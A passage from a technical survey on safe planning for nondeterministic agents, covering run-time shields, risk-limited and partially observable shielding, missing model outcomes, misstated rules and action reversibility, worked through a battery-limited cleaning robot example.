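A stronger assumption about the environment could make a compliant plan possible. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats fairness as one of many conditions on the environment that temporal logic can express. If we assume that the trip home never uses 2 units, scrubbing once per trip complies with the battery rule at capacity 4. Assuming this has the same effect as deleting that outcome from the model, and the plan is no longer guaranteed to comply if the assumption is false.

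### Accepting a limited risk

If reliable probabilities are available, a designer can limit the probability of a violation instead of forbidding violations entirely. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculate the lowest risk that can follow each available action within a fixed number of steps. Their shield blocks an action if it is too risky compared with the safest one. The agent therefore always has at least one action left, even if all of them are dangerous.

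Könighofer and colleagues do this calculation while the agent is on its way to the next decision, such as when a robot is driving down a corridor, so the shield doesn't need a table of every possible state. They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake.

At capacity 4, let *p* be the probability that the trip home uses 2 units, and suppose each scrub works half the time. When the robot arrives with 3 units, returning at once carries no risk and scrubbing carries a risk of *p*. A shield that accepts this risk allows one scrub per trip. But the robot may need many trips, so the probability that it breaks the rule before finishing rises to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). When *p* is small, this is nearly 2*p*, or about 0.2 per cent if *p* is one in a thousand. The risk of the whole task can therefore exceed the limit on the risk of each decision.

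The options compare as follows for the robot at capacity 4:

| Approach | What it gives up | Is the rule absolute? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort for goal and rule together | any guarantee of success | no | scrubs once per trip and risks an empty battery |
| Tiers with the rule first | the guarantee of reaching the goal | yes, if the robot can guarantee it at the start | stays safe but never scrubs |
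| Maximum guarantee | some of the objectives | only if the user makes it mandatory, and only until the objectives are met | keeps the rule, since it cannot guarantee a clean room |
| Fairness for some actions | protection against some endless failures | yes | still has no compliant policy |
| Limited probability | certainty | no | scrubs once per trip if the limit allows it |

### Outcomes missing from the model

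A compliant policy can still break the rule if the model is wrong, because the guarantee covers only the outcomes in the model. Suppose Return can also use 3 units, perhaps because the carpet is wet. The cautious robot with capacity 5 reaches the room with 4 units, has 3 after scrubbing, and may arrive home with none.

Adding the missing outcome restores the guarantee, but it may leave no compliant policy. The robot now needs 4 units when it starts home, so with capacity *C* it can scrub at most *C* − 5 times per trip. At capacity 5, it can't scrub at all. A 6-unit battery would allow one scrub per trip. But if some rare fault could drain any amount of charge, no battery would be large enough, and the robot could obey the rule only by never leaving the dock.

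The designers of planning experiments face the same trade-off. In the tests of *FONDANT*, one domain originally allowed tyre changes to fail, and only 3 of its 15 problems had a strong solution. Removing that outcome raised the number to 12. In an air-travel domain where actions could have no effect, removing that outcome raised the number from 0 to 15. However, a policy for the simplified tyre domain offers no guarantees if a tyre change fails.

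One compromise is to use several models, each with its own guarantee. If the trip home uses at most 2 units, the cautious robot at capacity 5 never empties its battery. If the trip may use 3, the same robot can still guarantee that it reaches the dock, where it can recharge. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest extending their adaptive method this way, so that the agent aims for less as the environment becomes less predictable.

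The agent can also correct its model as it gains experience. Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier work on *adaptive* shields, which estimate probabilities during operation and are periodically recomputed from the updated model. This helps only after the agent has collected evidence. After 100 trips without a 3-unit return, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of such a return is still about 3 per cent per trip.

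### Facts the agent cannot see

FOND planning also assumes that the agent always knows the current state. Suppose the robot's battery has aged and sometimes charges only to 4 units, although the gauge still shows 5. The cautious policy then scrubs when it should go home. If the robot cannot distinguish the two cases, its actions must be safe in both, and at capacity 4 no policy can guarantee the goal safely. Observation errors can have the same effect, as when wrong labels sometimes misled MENTOR.

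Partially observable planning includes such hidden facts in the model. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2024) studies partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which outcomes have probabilities and the agent has incomplete information about the state. It requires the agent to reach the goal with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0. This resembles a shield-compliant strong-cyclic solution, except that the agent must act without knowing the exact state.

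Their shields remove actions that would make these two conditions impossible to meet, and a planner that works while the agent acts chooses among the rest. Sheng and colleagues compared four versions, some of which split the problem into parts to scale better. On large test problems, the shields kept the agent safe where the unshielded planner did not, and they added very little planning time. They still depend on a correct model of what can be hidden, and a model will leave out battery ageing, for example, if nobody has considered it.

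### Rules that say the wrong thing

A planner can perfectly enforce a rule that is not what its author meant. The battery rule forbids the robot from arriving at the dock with an empty battery. This is correct if the rule is meant to prevent damage from deep discharge. But if the author only wanted to keep the robot from getting stranded, the rule should be ¬(*empty* ∧ ¬*docked*), which forbids an empty battery only away from the dock.

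This change makes the task solvable at capacity 4. The robot can scrub once per trip and arrive home with no charge left, which is safe because it can recharge there. So when a planner finds no compliant policy, it is worth checking the rule's purpose before buying a larger battery or accepting a risk.

A rule can also be too weak. The no-return rule requires the room to be clean whenever the robot comes back. A robot that drains its battery in the dirty room and never comes back obeys this rule. A goal would exclude this behaviour in a plan, but a run-time shield that enforced only the rule would allow it.

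De Giacomo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both note that users may struggle to express everything they want in one specification, and give this as a reason to support several objectives. Neither paper measures how often users write the wrong formula. Max-guarantee synthesis might help find errors, since the objectives it leaves out show where the specification conflicts with itself or with the environment. However, it cannot detect a formula that is easy to satisfy but has the wrong meaning.

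### Recovering from a surprise

After an unexpected outcome, the agent's policy may have no action for its current state, because many planners compute actions only for states the agent is expected to reach. FONDANT's basic algorithm covers every state from which success is possible. The faster version leaves out states that are unreachable according to the model, but the agent may end up in one of them if the model is wrong.

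The agent can replan from its current state, but this fails if it has already broken the shield. A shield must be true in the initial state, so no compliant plan starts from (dock, dirty, 0), even though the robot could charge and continue. The designer has to decide what should apply after a violation, for example that the rule must hold again from the next state on.

Ideally, an agent would know before acting how hard it will be to recover. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* calculates what it costs to undo an action. An action is *weakly* reversible if, after each of its outcomes, the agent has some chance of getting back to the state it started from. It is *strongly* reversible if the agent has a policy that guarantees its return under fairness.

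The paper defines a budget for each kind of reversal. For weak reversal, each outcome has a lowest-cost successful way back, and the budget is the highest of these costs. For strong reversal, the budget is the highest cost the agent can incur before it gets back. If the way back contains a loop, fairness may guarantee that the agent eventually returns, but the cost has no upper limit.

In one example, an agent shops online. Returning a shipped item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart is easy to undo, with a strong budget of 1. After placing an order, the agent may have to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart, so the weak budget is 12. Adding the item can fail repeatedly, so the cost of this route back has no worst-case limit.

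Our robot example shows that an action can be reversible without being safe. If the robot leaves the dock with a full battery, it can undo Go in two actions, by returning and charging. A successful scrub is irreversible, because nothing makes the room dirty again, but we want the room to stay clean. If the robot drains its battery on the way home, it can recharge, but the violation remains in the trace.

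The experiments covered 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains. The method found a way to weakly reverse 900 of them, proved 158 irreversible and left 813 undecided. Of the 900, 383 also had a strong reversal with a limited cost. When every action cost 1, the median budget for these was a single action. For another 506, the strong reversal it found contained a loop, but 504 of these came from one air-travel domain, so the total is weak evidence of how common such loops are. The method searches only for reversals that use the variables in the action's precondition, so a lower-cost or loop-free reversal may exist.

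The paper suggests that an agent ask a person for approval before taking any action that has no acceptable strong budget. The experiments did not test whether asking for approval prevents harm. The budgets depend on the same model as the original plan, so an outcome missing from the model could make the recovery fail too.
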